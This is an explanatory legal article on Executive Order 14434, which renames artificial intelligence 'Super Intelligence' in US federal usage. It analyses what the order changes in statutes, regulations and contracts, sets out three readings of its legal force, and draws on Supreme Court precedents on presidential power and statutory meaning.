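# Executive Order 14434: what renaming AI "Super Intelligence" changes in US statutes, contracts and the federal definition of AI

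## What the order says and what kind of law it is

US President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on 29 September 2026. It directs executive departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The new name covers the same technology because the order uses the existing definition of artificial intelligence in federal law. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording. The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition that Congress could enact.

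Most of the order concerns vocabulary, which can matter a good deal in law. If Congress gives an agency money for research on artificial intelligence, or a contract forbids a supplier to use artificial intelligence without permission, the scope of the funding or the ban depends on what the term covers. Whether changing the name can alter anyone's duties, rights or powers depends first on what sort of legal instrument an executive order is.

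The new name is also easily confused with an older term, "superintelligence" (one word, lower case), which researchers use for a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes a company founder who defines it as "intelligence that surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field". The same article mixes up the two terms when it describes the order as replacing AI with "SI or superintelligence". The order's "Super Intelligence" does not require superhuman ability, so it can cover a modest program that forecasts electricity demand.

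### Statutes, regulations, executive orders and contracts

A statute is a law that Congress enacts. Both chambers pass the same text, and then either the president signs it or two thirds of each chamber vote to override his veto. The order borrows its definition of AI from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, a statute that Congress enacted as part of a large defence bill over Trump's veto. His objections to the bill had nothing to do with AI. Lawyers cite the definition as 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3), meaning title 15 of the United States Code, section 9401, paragraph 3. Only Congress can amend or repeal a statute, but courts settle disputes about what its words mean.

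A regulation is a rule that an agency writes under a power Congress has given it. The agency usually publishes a proposal, invites public comment, and then publishes a final version with its reasons. A regulation can bind companies and individuals much as a statute does, within the limits of the statute that authorizes it. The agency normally has to repeat this procedure to change a regulation. A president can order the agency to start that process but cannot replace words in the regulation himself.

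An executive order is a numbered directive from the president that requires officials within the executive branch to take or stop some action, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*. Each order cites the authority the president relies on, which must come from the Constitution or a statute. Officials have to follow the order because the president is their superior. Orders are also easy to undo, since any president can revoke one by signing another. For example, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, on the safe development of AI, lasted until Trump rescinded it through Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

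A federal contract binds both the agency and the supplier, and changing it takes the consent of both unless a clause lets the government order certain changes alone. Grant recipients similarly accept written conditions along with the money. An executive order can reach private companies if the president uses it to tell agencies which clauses to include in their contracts. Trump did this in March 2026 with Order 14398, which requires clauses prohibiting certain diversity practices among contractors. Order 14434 is milder, as it tells agencies what words to use themselves.

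A statute prevails over any regulation or executive order that conflicts with it. The president can therefore direct an agency only where Congress has left the agency a choice.

Executive orders and regulations both appear in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), for example, is Trump's earlier Executive Order 14409. He signed it on 2 June 2026, and the Register published it three days later in volume 91 at page 34565 (91 Fed. Reg. 34565).

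Publication gives legal notice to the people the document binds, whether or not they have read it. Courts also take "judicial notice" of the document's contents, so nobody has to prove in a lawsuit what it contains. According to a disclaimer on the website of the Federal Register (2025), the web version of the daily issue provides neither kind of notice, and anyone doing legal research should check it against an official edition.

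Publication in the Federal Register cannot widen a document's reach. An instruction to agencies remains one after it is printed, and officials must follow it from the day it is signed unless it sets another date. The Federal Register statute does not require publication of orders that take effect only against federal agencies and their staff, although the government routinely prints them. The page number attached to Order 14434 is therefore no evidence that the public has to obey it.

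### From speech to signature

Trump announced the new name in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). He then held a poll on his Truth Social network. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), 65% of more than 50,000 votes were for "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". Trump signed the order on 29 September, and the Federal Register published it in October at 91 Fed. Reg. 63129.

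On the day he signed Order 14434, Trump and the heads of six technology companies also signed a voluntary accord on safety controls. The accord is a separate document, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, and the companies' promises in it are not part of the order. Some early coverage mistakenly treated the accord's signature page as part of the order.

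### The reason for the new name

At the United Nations, Trump argued that the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, as Nwafor (2026) reported in *UNGA: Trump replaces AI With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order itself gives a different reason for the new name, based on capability. It states that today's frontier systems, meaning the most capable ones, "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". It adds that they also amplify human ingenuity and that the government's terminology ought to reflect that. Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026), a report from the news agency ANI, quotes the passage.

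The White House published a *Fact Sheet* (2026) within minutes of posting the order. According to Stanciuc, it criticizes the name "artificial intelligence" for implying tools that only copy human thinking. The computer scientist John McCarthy used that name in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College, which is why the order says the technology has outgrown a 70-year-old framework. The fact sheet is publicity and may help a reader see what the president wanted, but agencies take their instructions from the order.

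The stated reason does not fit the order's scope very well. It concerns frontier systems, while the new name applies to everything the existing definition counts as artificial intelligence, including plenty of software that only automates one discrete task. This does not make the order invalid, since a president may choose his own administration's vocabulary for a reason that applies to only some of what he renames. But the definition determines what "Super Intelligence" covers, and the stated reason is a poor guide to it.

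### The instruction to agencies and its limit

The operative part of the order is the instruction to use the new terms. According to the law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, it covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory materials. A non-statutory document is one whose wording is not set by statute. For example, Congress has not prescribed the wording of a Department of Energy official's letter about a research programme, so the president may prescribe it.

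Trump had made the same distinction a year earlier in Order 14347 of 5 September 2025, which let the Department of Defense call itself the "Department of War" in non-statutory communications. The department has since used that name on its website and in public, but its legal name is still the Department of Defense because only Congress can change it.

Only executive departments and agencies have to comply with Order 14434. Congress, the courts, the states, companies and newspapers may keep writing "AI". Stanciuc (2026), in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ is ‘the enemy’*, makes this point about a remark Trump made in early October, and it also applies to his later statements. On 27 October he promised on Truth Social to remove the old phrase from relevant documents "and everything else", and urged *The Wall Street Journal* to adopt his term. EconoTimes'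 *Trump Pledges to Ban ‘AI’ Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026) notes that the post contained no date and no means of enforcement. Such a post does not amend an executive order. To make a wider rule, Trump would have to sign it and have legal authority over the people it covered.

The instruction applies to the "maximum extent permitted by law", so it does not apply where a statute requires something else. That will not happen often, since few statutes specify the wording of a press release or a web page. Stanciuc takes the phrase as an admission that the order may have limited reach. This seems to read too much into it, because presidents put the phrase, or a similar one, into orders of every kind, including some with large effects.

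Congress created the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee under that name, which appears in the statutory text in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*. An agency might call the committee something else in a newsletter, but it would be wise to use the name Congress chose in a document that has to identify the committee for legal purposes.

The president enforces an order like this within the government the way an employer enforces a style rule, by telling people to comply and, as a last resort, replacing them. In early December, more than two months after the president signed the order, Giella found that some federal agencies were still using "AI".

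### "Will not acknowledge"

Free Press Journal quotes the order as saying that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of 'Artificial Intelligence' and 'AI' in any applicable setting". Most reports paraphrase this as a refusal to "recognize" the old terms, which is a little misleading. In law, recognising something often means giving it legal effect, as when a government recognises a foreign state or a court recognises a right. Acknowledging a usage is vaguer and weaker.

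An agency official almost certainly could not ignore a company's application because it calls the product "AI", though the sentence might suggest this if read literally. The sentence is part of a statement of policy, and the limit "to the maximum extent permitted by law" applies to the whole statement. If a statute requires an agency to consider an application, the agency has to consider it, whatever the applicant calls the product. "Applicable setting" most naturally means a setting to which the instruction applies, namely the government's own non-statutory documents.

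The literal reading is also impractical, because the order explains its new term by pointing to a statutory definition of "artificial intelligence". An official who declined to acknowledge that phrase could not work out what Super Intelligence means. The sentence is best read as an emphatic form of the instruction beside it, which is to use the new words and not keep the old ones alongside them.

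### The borrowed definition

In the order, Super Intelligence covers whatever section 9401(3) defines as artificial intelligence, in short a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by humans. Wiley concludes that the order changes federal terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers. A system that counted as AI on 28 September counted as SI on 30 September, and unusual capability does not make any other system SI.

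Edwards (2026), in *Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Executive Order, Industry Accord*, reports that the arrangement lasts until a president or Congress acts otherwise. A president could sign a new order giving "Super Intelligence" another meaning in the government's letters and reports, but that order would not change the definition of "artificial intelligence" that Congress wrote in section 9401(3). The two terms would then no longer match, and an official writing about a statutory programme would have to keep track of both.

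### The exemption for documents already issued

The order applies going forward and does not require agencies to revise existing regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or other historical documents. Order 14409, which the same president signed in June 2026, therefore keeps "Artificial Intelligence" in its title.

This exemption removes a duty to revise old documents but does not forbid revising them. Wiley writes that such documents stay unchanged unless later executive or agency action, or a new statute, modifies them, and any such change has to follow the procedure for that type of document. Changing a regulation usually requires a proposal and public comment, while changing a contract requires negotiating with the supplier or relying on a clause that allows the change.

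The order is harder to apply to websites, because a page that an agency wrote in 2024 is still public. According to EconoTimes, Department of Energy guidance of 14 October applies the order to the department's official materials but does not require updates to content it had already published. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary standards for AI, "is working to update its communications" to include the new term, according to a statement on its website quoted by Wiley. Both approaches are consistent with the order, and readers searching federal websites will have to look for both names for years.

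### The 60-day task

The last substantive provision requires the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology (APST), Michael Kratsios, to submit draft legislative language for a federal definition of SI within 60 days of the signing, by 28 November 2026. He must consult the heads of agencies where appropriate. According to Edwards, the proposal must evaluate whether the new definition should expand or replace the existing one, identify conforming amendments (changes to other statutes so that their wording agrees with the new definition), and recommend any further steps the president should take.

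Reports disagree about where the draft goes. Edwards reports that Kratsios prepares it for the president, while Free Press Journal and Open Magazine's *Artificial No More, Donald Trump Renames AI ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) report that he submits it to Congress. The draft has no legal force either way. A member of Congress would have to introduce it as a bill, and both chambers would have to pass it.

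This task is good evidence that the White House did not think an executive order could change the definition in section 9401(3), because drafting legislation to change it would then be unnecessary.

### The closing provisions

Modern executive orders nearly always end with a few general provisions in standard wording. These preserve agencies' statutory powers and the budget functions of the Office of Management and Budget, and they make the order subject to applicable law and available funds. They also include a disclaimer that the order creates no right or benefit enforceable in court against the United States.

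Edwards's list of main provisions does not include this boilerplate, so it would be unsafe to base an argument about Order 14434 on the boilerplate's exact words. Where the usual disclaimer appears, it prevents a private person from suing under the order itself. Under such a disclaimer, neither a software company that wants an agency to write "SI" in a report nor a citizen who prefers "AI" could use the order to have a judge require the change.

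The disclaimer in the closing section makes little difference here. The order contains no promises to anyone outside the government, so a court would have trouble finding a private right in it even without the disclaimer. The disclaimer also would not protect an agency from every lawsuit. If an agency rejected a valid application because the applicant had written "AI", the applicant would sue under the statute that governs applications, and the agency could not defend itself by citing an order that applies only as far as the law permits.

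The table sets out the position that follows from these provisions, with the person or body able to alter it.

| Effect of the order | Subject | Who can alter the position |
|---|---|---|
| Changes at once | Wording of new federal letters, public statements, web content, reports and policy papers | The president, by another order |
| Changes at once | Official policy towards the old term in those same materials | The president, by another order |
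| Does not change | Statutes that contain the words "artificial intelligence", including section 9401(3) | Congress |
| Does not change | Regulations already issued | The agency responsible, normally after public comment; Congress |
| Does not change | Contracts and grants already issued | The parties, or the agency alone where the terms allow it |
| Does not change | The range of technologies that federal law treats as AI | Congress |
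| Does not change | The vocabulary of companies, states, courts and the press | Each of them for itself |
| Left for later | A statutory definition of Super Intelligence | Kratsios drafts; Congress decides |
| Left for later | Conforming amendments to other statutes | Congress |
| Left for later | Further steps to apply the new definition across the executive branch | The president, on Kratsios's recommendations |

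## Three readings of the order's legal force

Lawyers and journalists writing about the order mostly agree on what it contains but differ on how much it matters. Some argue that it changes the government's wording but not the law. Others see it as the first step in an effort to change statutes. A third reading is that, until Congress acts, companies can get into legal trouble because federal agencies use one name for the technology and nearly everyone else uses another.

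### A change of words

Jennifer Dickey, a lawyer at the firm Dykema, gave the clearest statement of the words-only reading the day after the signing. In *AI by any other name?* (2026), written for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, she calls the immediate change "linguistic, not a wholesale rewrite of U.S. laws governing AI".

The argument rests on the borrowed definition. If the Department of Energy publishes a report on Super Intelligence in the management of power grids, a reader can replace the new term with "artificial intelligence" throughout without changing the report's meaning. The new name therefore gives an agency no new power and takes none away.

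The journalist Stanciuc sums up the order as "Same technology, same legal definition, but two new letters." Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a commentary page that tracks how quickly agencies adopt the new name, also says that the order changes the name but not the thing named, and notes that it gives agencies no date by which to switch. Three days after the signing, the White House website still had the words "Lead the World in AI", without breaching anything.

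The order has some legal effect because it changes the duties of federal staff. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that in October the department sent its staff a cable applying the new wording to emails, speeches, websites and official titles. A diplomat who ignores the cable is disobeying a binding instruction. The cable also preserves legal language and historical records, as one would expect under the words-only reading.

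Dickey's wording is also more careful than the slogans. She limits her claim to the "immediate" change and says that the order borrows the existing definition "for now", so her argument would still hold if the law changed next year.

### A first step towards new statutes

Wiley says in the title of its 2 October alert that the order "Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes". The best evidence for this reading is the 60-day drafting task, the only substantive part of the order with a deadline.

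Besides its instruction to agencies, the order requires Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to consider expanding the old definition, which would bring in systems that the law does not cover today. This suggests that Trump wanted more than a change of vocabulary, contrary to the words-only reading.

Wiley thinks the points Kratsios made in a speech to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September "seem likely to be the foundation" for any change to the definition. Kratsios said that advances in SI offered large gains in economic growth, science and national competitiveness, and he argued against new international governance structures that might constrain innovation. He also described American work on testing models, coordinating cybersecurity and giving police tools against harmful uses.

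This is a reasonable guess, but the speech is weak evidence about a definition. It sets out what the administration wants to do about the technology, which is a separate question from which systems count. Kratsios's points are consistent with either a broad or a narrow definition. Someone who opposes new international bodies could want a broad one, so that federal research money reaches many projects, or a narrow one that excludes ordinary software.

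The drafting task could also produce very little. Congress might keep the words of section 9401(3) and put "Super Intelligence" in front of them. That would amend the statute, so the people who called the order a first step would have been right. But the change would be only in wording, because federal law would still cover the same technologies.

Wiley wrote a month before the midterm elections, which have made new legislation harder to predict. WilmerHale, another law firm, reports in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that many people have called the results a "blue tidal wave", meaning large Democratic gains at the federal and state levels. Giella quotes a 1 December post by Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, who guarantees that Congress will not call artificial intelligence SI from next year. Lieu makes an exception for a frontier language model that has reached or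 is close to "the high bar of super intelligence". He uses the term roughly as researchers do, more narrowly than the order does.

Lieu is only one representative and cannot guarantee what Congress will do. The present definition became law inside a defence bill that had little to do with AI, and a new one could pass the same way. But Lieu's post shows that some members may reject "Super Intelligence" as the order uses it and still use the phrase with another meaning.

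### Two official vocabularies

Dickey considers the renaming less important than how an organisation should cope when "SI" appears in federal material while statutes, state laws, contracts, internal policies and supplier questionnaires still use "AI". She calls this "the more important governance question". The two terms may refer to the same systems in some settings, she writes, "but not necessarily in every legal or operational context".

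Wiley raises the same concern more briefly and conditionally, writing that the order "may have other ramifications" if federal terminology begins to diverge from the terms in international industry standards, best practices, state laws, corporate governance frameworks and compliance programmes. It expects agencies to use the new term in solicitations (invitations to bid), guidance and other documents that companies have to read closely.

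In a hypothetical case, a company sells a federal hospital appointment software that predicts which patients will miss their visits. The hospital sends a questionnaire asking whether the product contains Super Intelligence. A sales manager who takes the term to mean superhuman machines answers no. The answer is wrong because the definition the order borrows covers software that makes predictions towards an objective set by people. The company has not violated Order 14434, which does not bind it, but it has given a federal agency a false answer. Any penalty would come from whatever law governs the questionnaire.

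The manager's mistake is easy to make. Even the association that trains AI governance staff made it in the summary above Dickey's article, which gives the government's new term as one word, "superintelligence", although her text uses two.

On 30 September, the day after Trump signed his order, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed one requiring state agencies to keep the term artificial intelligence "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". The two orders do not conflict in law, since Trump's governs federal agencies and Newsom's governs California's, although Giella writes that Newsom's directly contradicts Trump's. A company that sells the same program to both governments will still have to describe it under two names. In this respect, the divergence had already started when Wiley treated it as a possibility on 2 October.

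Giella also found federal agencies mixing the two terms within single documents. On its page about Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the AI supply chain, the State Department calls the initiative its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced research awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but the announcement uses "AI" to describe six of the 12 Office of Science projects it lists.

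These examples are untidy but mostly harmless, because nobody's duties depend on the Pax Silica page. The federal Super Intelligence Task Force is a better example for the two-vocabularies reading. According to Giella, it recently announced guidance on AI compliance. Companies read such guidance to learn what the government expects, and a compliance officer who searches government websites only for "artificial intelligence" might miss a document issued under the task force's name.

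Inconsistent wording may become riskier in the coming year, when WilmerHale expects more congressional oversight and enforcement activity. The firm advises companies to check that any voluntary commitments they make are consistent with what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. That advice is about commitments in general, but it is harder to follow when a company reports on its "SI" to the federal government and its "AI" to California. An investigator comparing the two reports could reasonably ask whether they cover the same products.

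A company can remove much of this risk by adding a line to its internal policy saying that "AI" includes anything a federal document calls "Super Intelligence" in the order's sense. That line would have protected the sales manager in the example if he had read the policy.

The line in the policy would not resolve differences among state laws and private contracts, which often define AI in their own ways, so a system may count as AI under one and not under another. That problem is older than the order, but the new name makes it a little harder to notice, since a reader may attribute a difference between "SI" and "AI" to Trump's vocabulary when the documents actually cover different systems. The line would also become outdated if Congress gave Super Intelligence a meaning of its own.

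### How far the readings are compatible

Wiley consistently holds all three positions in a single alert. It accepts that the scope of federal law has not changed so far, and it also points to possible amendments and diverging terms. Dickey combines the words-only reading with the worry about two vocabularies. She also lists the drafting task among her main points, though she emphasizes it less than Wiley does.

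The three positions are compatible because they address different questions. One is whether the law changed on 29 September, which the borrowed definition largely answers. Another is a forecast of whether the order will lead to new statutes. The third is whether having two vocabularies might confuse people reading official documents, which can happen even when a document's legal meaning is settled.

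Renaming a street is similar. It doesn't change who owns the houses, but a court summons sent to the old address can go astray, and the person who fails to appear may suffer for it. The renaming can therefore leave property law unchanged and still give residents a reason to check their post.

Disagreement begins when readers draw too much from one position. Even if no law has changed, a company may not be able to ignore the new term in a federal questionnaire. The existence of a drafting task does not show that a wider definition is coming, and a company that rewrote all its contracts now to say "Super Intelligence" would be preparing for a statute that may never exist. Having two vocabularies can raise an organisation's risk of error without giving it any new duty, and advisers who confuse the risk with a duty will frighten clients more than the order warrants.

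The words-only reading best describes the order's direct legal effect outside the government, on the evidence so far. The case for practical risk is also sound, although the likely harm is modest and mostly avoidable. The first-step reading correctly describes the process the order starts, but the importance of that process depends on what a Congress that has not yet met will do.

Four questions decide how far each reading holds:

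1. **Can an executive order affect what a statute means?** The words-only reading assumes that a judge interpreting "artificial intelligence" in a statute will give no weight to the president's new term or his reasons for it. If the order could influence the judge even slightly, the change would be more than linguistic.

2. **Does the order touch contracts and regulations?** It leaves existing ones alone, but Wiley expects the new term to appear in solicitations. Once it enters the terms of a contract, a misunderstanding could cost a supplier money.

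3. **What does the present definition cover?** Everyone agrees that Super Intelligence means whatever section 9401(3) means. That is reassuring only if people can tell which systems section 9401(3) includes, and the hospital software suggests that they may be surprised.

4. **Will Congress enact a new definition?** If it does not, the first-step reading will have described a step that led nowhere, and the two vocabularies could last as long as the order does. If it does, the answer to the third question may change as well.

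## Whether the order can change what a statute means

A president can tell the executive branch which words to use but cannot rewrite a statute, and courts interpret a statute's words according to what they meant when Congress enacted it. These limits come from Supreme Court cases about steel mills, tax breaks, stock options and herring boats. None of the cases concerned AI, but together they leave an executive order very little room to change what "artificial intelligence" means in the US Code.

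### The president and the text of a statute

Nobody seriously disputes that the president controls official vocabulary. The Constitution vests the executive power in him, and the heads of departments answer to him. An instruction about wording does not need an executive order. On 23 September, six days before Trump signed Order 14434, the State Department was telling diplomats in its international organizations bureau to use "super intelligence" in all communications, according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026).

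Agencies can carry out such an instruction thoroughly. On 2 October, Inside the Suits counted 45 uses of "AI" on AI.gov and none of "Super Intelligence". By 29 October the site was titled "SI.gov" and no longer used "AI" anywhere. Congress had not prescribed the site's wording, so the White House could change all of it.

The limit on presidential orders comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman expected a strike to stop steel production, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had rejected a proposal to allow such seizures when it rewrote labour law in 1947. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to issue an order must come from a statute or the Constitution,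 and that the Constitution limits his role in lawmaking to recommending and vetoing laws.

Judges now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the same case. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized his action and weakest when he acted against Congress's will. Where Congress had said nothing, the president's power was uncertain and depended on the circumstances. Congress has said nothing about what to call AI in a departmental press release, and a president probably has the power to manage his own staff's writing. But an order that claimed to replace the words "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) would contradict Congress's choice of words, and the president's power would be at its weakest.

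Congress tried to give the president the power to change statutes in the Line Item Veto Act of 1996, which let him sign a bill and then cancel particular spending items and certain narrow tax breaks. In 1997 President Bill Clinton cancelled both a tax break for people who sold food-processing companies to farmers' cooperatives and a provision that would have spared New York from repaying some Medicaid money. The Court struck down the act in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), again by 6–3. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that cancelling a provision amends the statute, and that nothing in the Constitution authorizes a president "to enact, to amend, or to repeal statutes". Like the original statute, an amendment must pass both chambers and then go to the president, a step called presentment.

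*Clinton* is the more striking precedent for Order 14434 because an act of Congress had authorized the president's action in that case, and he still lost. No statute lets Trump revise the terms used in the US Code. Nor does he supervise the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, which compiles the Code and is part of the House of Representatives.

Order 14434 is consistent with all of this, because it borrows its definition from the statute. If Trump revoked the order, section 9401(3) would still mean what it means today.

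### What the words meant when Congress enacted them

*Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018) makes it difficult for a president to change how judges read a statute while leaving its text alone. A 1937 statute taxed railway workers on "any form of money remuneration", and the government argued that this included stock options, which railways began to give their employees decades later. The Court disagreed by 5–4. Justice Neil Gorsuch concluded that people in 1937 understood "money" to mean a medium of exchange. He held that stock did not qualify, however valuable it was, and that the government's later view of the word could not change the result.

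The important date for section 9401(3) is 1 January 2021, when it became law. An order signed in September 2026 is poor evidence of what a phrase meant more than five years earlier. The everyday meaning of "artificial intelligence" also matters less than usual here, because Congress defined the term, and courts follow a statutory definition even where it departs from ordinary speech. A judge might still need the ordinary meaning of words inside the definition, such as "predictions" and "decisions", but the order does not redefine any of them.

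A fixed meaning can still cover new inventions. Gorsuch's example was wages paid by electronic transfer, which count as money remuneration even if such transfers were uncommon in 1937. Likewise, a model that did not exist in 2020 counts as artificial intelligence under section 9401(3) if it does what the definition describes.

This matters because a developer with a statutory duty to report on its artificial intelligence might argue that the order ends that duty. In a passage Giella quotes, the order describes frontier systems as increasingly "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". The developer might claim that the president has officially declared its product to be something greater than artificial intelligence, so the duty no longer applies.

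The developer's claim should fail. The statutory definition depends on what a system does and sets no upper limit on how well the system does it. The order's definition also places everything it calls Super Intelligence inside the statutory term. The passage about a new era weakens the claim too, since calling something "not merely" a car usually implies that it is still a car.

Under the rule in *Wisconsin Central*, the order can influence legal meaning only through statutes that Congress has not yet written. If Congress used "Super Intelligence" in a 2027 statute without defining it, a judge would ask what the phrase meant in 2027. The order and the many official documents that follow it would be evidence of that meaning, but so would researchers' older and much narrower use of "superintelligence". Congress should define the term rather than leave a court to choose between the two meanings.

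In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must reach their own view of what a statute means and may not defer to an agency simply because the wording is ambiguous. The decision overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 case under which courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even when the judges would have read it differently.

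Before 2024, an administration that wanted to broaden or narrow the meaning of "artificial intelligence" in a statute could have had the responsible agency adopt a debatable reading and defend it as reasonable. Now the agency has to persuade the judge that its reading is the best one, and a new name for the technology does little to support any particular reading.

### How agencies can influence the law without amending it

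The best reply to these cases is that judges never see the great majority of the decisions officials make under statutes, such as what to investigate, which applications to approve and what advice to publish. An official who has spent a year writing about "Super Intelligence" may start to read a statute about artificial intelligence with powerful frontier systems in mind.

The president also has a good deal of control over how the executive branch interprets the law. Under Trump's Order 14215 of February 2025, he and the attorney general provide authoritative interpretations of law for executive branch employees. If he announced that "artificial intelligence" in some statute meant only frontier systems, officials would apply that reading until a court rejected it. Order 14434 contains no such announcement, which could have far more effect than a change of name.

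The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Prisoners facing execution had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, and the agency had refused. Under that rule, an agency could concentrate on the largest AI models and neglect the credit-scoring or scheduling programs that the same statute covers, often without having to defend its choice in court.

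That would matter to the makers of those programs, but the statute would still cover their products. A later administration could enforce it against the makers, and so could a private person if the statute allowed private lawsuits. There is no evidence so far that the new name has changed any agency's priorities. An agency could focus on frontier systems just as easily while calling them AI.

Companies tend to follow published government guidance, such as the Super Intelligence Task Force's guidance on AI compliance, even where they suspect that a court would read the law differently, because fighting an investigation costs more than complying. The power to investigate therefore gives officials considerable influence, and putting "SI" on the cover of the guidance does not increase it.

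Guidance may also carry some weight in court. *Loper Bright* left in place a rule from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), in which employees of a meat-packing plant sought overtime pay for nights they spent on the premises waiting to answer fire alarms. The federal official who administered the overtime statute had published advice on when waiting counts as work. The Supreme Court said that such advice does not bind a judge but deserves respect according to how persuasive it is. That depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, whether its reasoning is valid, and how consistent the advice is with the agency's earlier and later statements.

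The renaming deserves almost no weight by those standards. Stanciuc points out that the order cites no consultation apart from Trump's poll on Truth Social. Its reasoning is about frontier systems, although the new name also covers ordinary software. The order also departs from the terms the administration used a few months earlier. More fundamentally, a judge applying *Skidmore* needs an agency's explanation of what a statute means, and the order does not interpret any statutory language.

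The same goes for officials who merely repeat the new term. On 13 November, during a nationwide halt to flights, a reporter asked the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be the cause. Mullin replied, "We call it 'SI' around here" before answering the question. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, thought Mullin almost seemed to be joking. The remark contains no reasoning about a statute, whether or not he was serious.

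By contrast, a judge could respect a technical report explaining why a certain kind of forecasting program makes "predictions" in the statutory sense, and the report ought to earn the same respect whether it called the program AI or SI. Under *Loper Bright*, an agency's reading is especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time of the statute and has kept to it since. That favours documents from 2021 over anything agencies have written since the order.

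Congress also sometimes authorizes an agency to define a term in a statute, and *Loper Bright* allows the agency to do so within the limits of that authority. The agency could then change the law's scope by regulation, but its authority would come from the statute, so it would not need Order 14434.

The executive branch has more freedom with terms it invents for its own programmes. Trump's June 2026 order on AI security, Order 14409, set up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" without defining the term. It gave officials 60 days to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service. Because the review was the administration's own and companies could decline to take part, officials could decide who was eligible without a change in statute.

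### The Gulf of America and the Department of War

Trump's earlier executive orders changing official names give some idea of what happens to the old names in law. On 20 January 2025 he signed Order 14172, which directed the interior secretary to rename the US continental shelf area of the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America" and to update the official database of place names. It also directed the Board on Geographic Names to issue guidance so that federal maps, contracts and other documents would use the new name.

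Order 14172 had firmer legal support than Order 14434. The earlier order cites a 1947 statute that gives the interior secretary and the Board on Geographic Names the job of standardizing place names for federal use. In Jackson's terms, Trump was acting with authority from Congress. No comparable statute lets anyone standardize the federal government's words for technologies.

The 1947 statute still did not let the secretary edit other acts of Congress. Order 14172 did not claim that he could, and it gave no instructions about statutes that say "Gulf of Mexico". The order also restored the name Mount McKinley to the mountain that the government had called Denali since 2015, but it kept the name of the surrounding Denali National Park and Preserve, which Congress had set by statute in 1980.

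Older statutes about the gulf kept their wording. One is the Gulf of Mexico Energy Security Act of 2006, which shares offshore oil revenue with nearby states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill to put the new name into law and to treat every mention of the Gulf of Mexico in federal law as a mention of the Gulf of America. The Senate had not passed it by the end of that year. Congress used the new name in its tax and spending law of July 2025, which requires oil and gas lease sales in the "Gulf of America region". The same law amends the 2006 act and cites it by its original title, so one statute contains both names for the same body of water.

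Order 14347, on the Department of War, is a closer model, and Order 14434 repeats some of its wording. The earlier order also gave the defense secretary 60 days to recommend the legislation and executive actions needed to make the new name permanent. But it was more explicit about the law, stating that statutory references to the Department of Defense "shall remain controlling until changed subsequently by the law".

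Those references remained. The annual defence bill that Congress passed in December 2025 still authorized money for the "Department of Defense". In July 2026, ten months after the order, the Congressional Research Service still described "Department of War" as a secondary designation. The 60-day recommendation evidently did not lead to a quick change in the law, which is a reason not to assume that the similar task in Order 14434 will.

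Order 14347 permits the department to use an additional title and directs other agencies to accommodate it, as long as this causes no confusion about legal obligations. Order 14434 gives staff a stronger instruction, directing every agency to stop using the old term wherever the law allows, but it has no more effect on a statute than Order 14347 does.

The comparison is less reassuring about confusion, because the gulf and the department are single things that anyone can identify under either name. People disagree about what counts as artificial intelligence, so a reader who sees a new name for it may well assume that the category has changed too.

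### An inventory of AI uses

The order's practical limits are easier to see in a document that Congress requires. The Advancing American AI Act of December 2022 requires the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, to have each agency prepare an inventory of its "artificial intelligence use cases". Agencies must include current and planned uses, share the inventory with other agencies, and publish it as far as practicable, with exceptions for sensitive information. The inventory requirement lasts until early 2028.

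Trump had created an earlier version of this duty in Order 13960 of December 2020. While the inventory rested on that order alone, he or his successor could have renamed, narrowed or abolished it with another order. Once Congress put the duty into a statute, the president could still control much of the wording but could no longer abolish the inventory or change what it must cover.

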